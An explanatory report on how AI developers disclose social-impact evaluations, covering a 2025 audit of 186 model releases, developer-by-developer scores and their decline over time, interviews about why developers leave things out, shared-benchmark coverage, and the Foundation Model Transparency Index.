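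Accuracy was still the leading metric two years later. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. For models that make yes-or-no predictions, accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a major machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which is devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency. More than half of the papers at both conferences used it. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score, which also takes a model's stated confidence into account. A paper can report accuracy alongside other measures, so the frequent use of accuracy doesn't mean that other measures were missing.

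### How the audit worked

Research papers are only indirect evidence about commercial models. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gathered the documents that more than 50 developers published with 186 model releases from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. They also found 248 later sources, of which 211 came from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 from developers who tested both their own models and other companies'.

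The researchers gave each document a score from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions of social impact:

- 0 means that it reports nothing.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as "We check for bias".
- 2 means a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, without enough detail about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

The difference between a 2 and a 3 matters because a score on BBQ, for example, means little to a reader who doesn't know the format of the questions. For environmental and financial costs, naming the type of processor or the training time was enough for a 1.

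Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85% and differed by more than one point on 4%.

The table shows how many releases had any report on each dimension, and how many third-party results the researchers found.

| Dimension | Releases with any report | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
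| Financial cost of building and running the model | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

Even the best-covered dimension is missing from half of the releases. For financial cost, the researchers counted third parties' estimates of what it costs to complete particular tasks, but not the prices that developers charge customers.

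### Developers and third parties

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third parties' reports scored 2.64. The gap is real, but these averages exaggerate it because omitted dimensions count as zeros for developers and not for third parties. A developer that fully describes its bias test but omits the other six dimensions gets one 3 and six 0s, an average of 0.43. An academic paper that fully describes one bias test scores 3, because nobody expects it to cover electricity or wages.

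The 0.77 includes results that developers published after release. The release documents alone average about 0.56, or about 1.7 if dimensions that scored zero are excluded. Developers therefore give less detail than outsiders even on the subjects they choose to cover, by about one point out of three. Part of this gap exists because the researchers accepted third-party papers only after peer review, and reviewers expect authors to explain their methods.

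Third parties can't fill all the gaps in what developers report. About half of their results concern sensitive content, and they focus mostly on popular American and Chinese models. They reported nothing about working conditions, because only the developer and its contractors know what the workers earn. They can estimate a model's electricity use, but they need to know how much computing the developer used and, preferably, where. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal even the postcode of their data centres.

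Developers also differ a great deal from one another. These are the average scores for all of each developer's releases in the audit:

| | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
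| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| xAI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Meta's score for environmental costs shows that a large company can report them in detail. Anthropic and Mistral reported nothing about these costs with any of their releases.

### The decline and partial recovery

Reports became less complete over time, which suggests that practice is not converging on the official lists. The next table combines the audit's quarterly averages into longer periods, weighted by the number of releases.

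| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to June 2025 | July to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | 17 | 38 | 74 | 36 | 11 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Unequal performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
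| All seven | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Reporting on bias fell by more than half between 2022 and the first half of 2025, and reporting on environmental costs fell by 85%. Reuel and colleagues say the environmental decline began after the third quarter of 2023, but the average had already dropped from 2.25 to 0.5 over the previous year.

The arrival of new developers that report little could explain part of this fall, but reporting also declined within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and the first two Llama models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern.

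In the third quarter of 2025, scores for bias, sensitive content and privacy rose above their 2022 levels, while the environmental score kept falling. The recovery is based on only 11 releases, so two or three unusually thorough documents could account for much of it.

### What the interviewees said

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people about why developers leave things out. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits that build or assess models, two at universities and one at a civil society group. The researchers found them through their own contacts and kept them anonymous, so the interviews suggest motives but don't show how common those motives are.

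One company employee said evaluations tend to happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing.

Other reasons were practical. An interviewee at a company said that most of the seven dimensions had no meaningful tests and that designing new ones took a lot of time. Another, at a non-profit, mentioned a shortage of researchers. Sensitive content did better because companies see it as a risk to their reputation and because it is easier to define, at least within one culture.

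### What the audit leaves out

The scores measure how fully a developer reported a test, not how good the test was, so higher scores would not prove better testing. A thorough description of a poor bias benchmark would still score 3. The researchers rightly argue that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test until the developer describes it.

The seven dimensions also omit some criteria from the earlier cases, including robustness, calibration, the reliability of agents and user trust. User trust is missing because the audit covers only qualities that developers can assess before anyone uses the model in a particular setting. The researchers also excluded joint reports with outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, because these concern other subjects, for instance whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer with a low score may therefore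 have published a long system card on subjects the audit didn't cover.

Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations that the audit covers. They disclosed this and applied the same procedure to every document.

### Shared benchmarks

A detailed report of a bias test doesn't help buyers compare models if no other developer uses the same test. Stanford HAI therefore checked which well-known benchmarks developers reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Separate tables cover nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of safety and responsible AI.

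Each table covers seven models and nine benchmarks, so it has 63 cells. Developers had published results for 36 cells in the table on general ability and five in the table on responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks. GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests.

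This is a stricter standard than the audit's, because a company's private bias test would count in the audit but not here. Stanford HAI notes that the leading developers run internal evaluations and attack their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely disclose the results in a form outsiders can compare. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena, the best-known independent sites, don't make up for this because they mostly rank models on reasoning, programming, mathematics and work with images.

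Some of the empty cells are defensible. A fairness metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic one, and some models already have near-perfect scores on BBQ, so another such score would give buyers little information. Neither reason applies to resistance to misuse, which is relevant to almost any chatbot and still varies widely between models.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

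A third measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covers much more than testing. It scores companies on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, computing, risks and the effects of their models after release. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It had been 37 in 2023.

The fall is partly due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. These four companies scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The stricter indicators could account for much of the rest, so the index is weak evidence that any particular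 company became more secretive.

The index is better evidence of how much companies differ within a year. IBM scored 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index also shows that companies often disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but say little about their methods, third-party involvement or how far the test questions overlap with the training data. Without information about that overlap, readers can't rule out memorised answers.

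### Newer system cards

All three measures cover reporting up to about the end of 2025. The audit's search for documents ended that October, shortly before GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Developers have since published model cards for several more generations of models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents them as trading cards, covers models from OpenAI's o3 to its Astra, as well as Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers can use it to compare the safety evidence for each model and look for gaps.

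The number of new cards doesn't show whether they cover more criteria. The audit's dataset and scoring guide are public, so other researchers could score the newer cards on the same scale to see whether the recovery of late 2025 lasted. They would need to add rows for robustness, calibration, over-refusal, sycophancy and cheating by agents, which the original seven dimensions don't include.

### Why so much goes unreported

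A lack of good tests explains some of the gaps. Privacy and working conditions scored low in almost every period, and researchers have no settled way to measure either. But a lack of tests can't explain why reporting on environmental impact is missing. Developers reported it in 2022, and a basic estimate of training energy takes only simple arithmetic, as in HELM.

Commercial incentives could explain more of the pattern. Companies report most about sensitive content, which could embarrass their customers, and have stopped reporting emissions, which could hurt their own reputations. Academic and non-profit developers, who have less at stake commercially, gave more detail on environmental impact than companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one, which would explain why they rank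 in the middle.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes, however, that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, not on industry-wide pressures. The audit supports this, since Meta and Mistral both release open models but had opposite records on reporting environmental impact.

Legal risk is harder to assess. A company that publishes evidence of bias might worry that someone will use it in court, and Reuel and colleagues propose legal protection for developers who report such findings in good faith. Their evidence comes from a few interviews, in which legal and commercial worries are hard to separate. The law can also push companies to test more. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, midway through the quarter when scores recovered. With so few releases, the timing may be a coincidence, and companies can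 meet a duty to document test results without publishing them.

Developers may also have moved their effort to other tests, especially of dangerous capabilities and of whether a model acts as its developer intends. The audit can't confirm this because it excludes most of that work, but Anthropic's results are consistent with it. The company scored below OpenAI, Google and Meta in the audit, yet Stanford HAI's table lists results for its Claude Opus 4.5 on more responsible AI benchmarks than for any other model. Such a shift could explain why bias received less attention, but not why environmental figures are missing, since a company can publish its electricity use without taking anyone away from safety testing.

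Some results exist but stay private or come out late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six to eighteen months after those models. By then many customers had already chosen a model. Outsiders can't tell whether a company kept a test's results private or never ran the test. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by using each system card to list every test they ran, including those with unpublished results.
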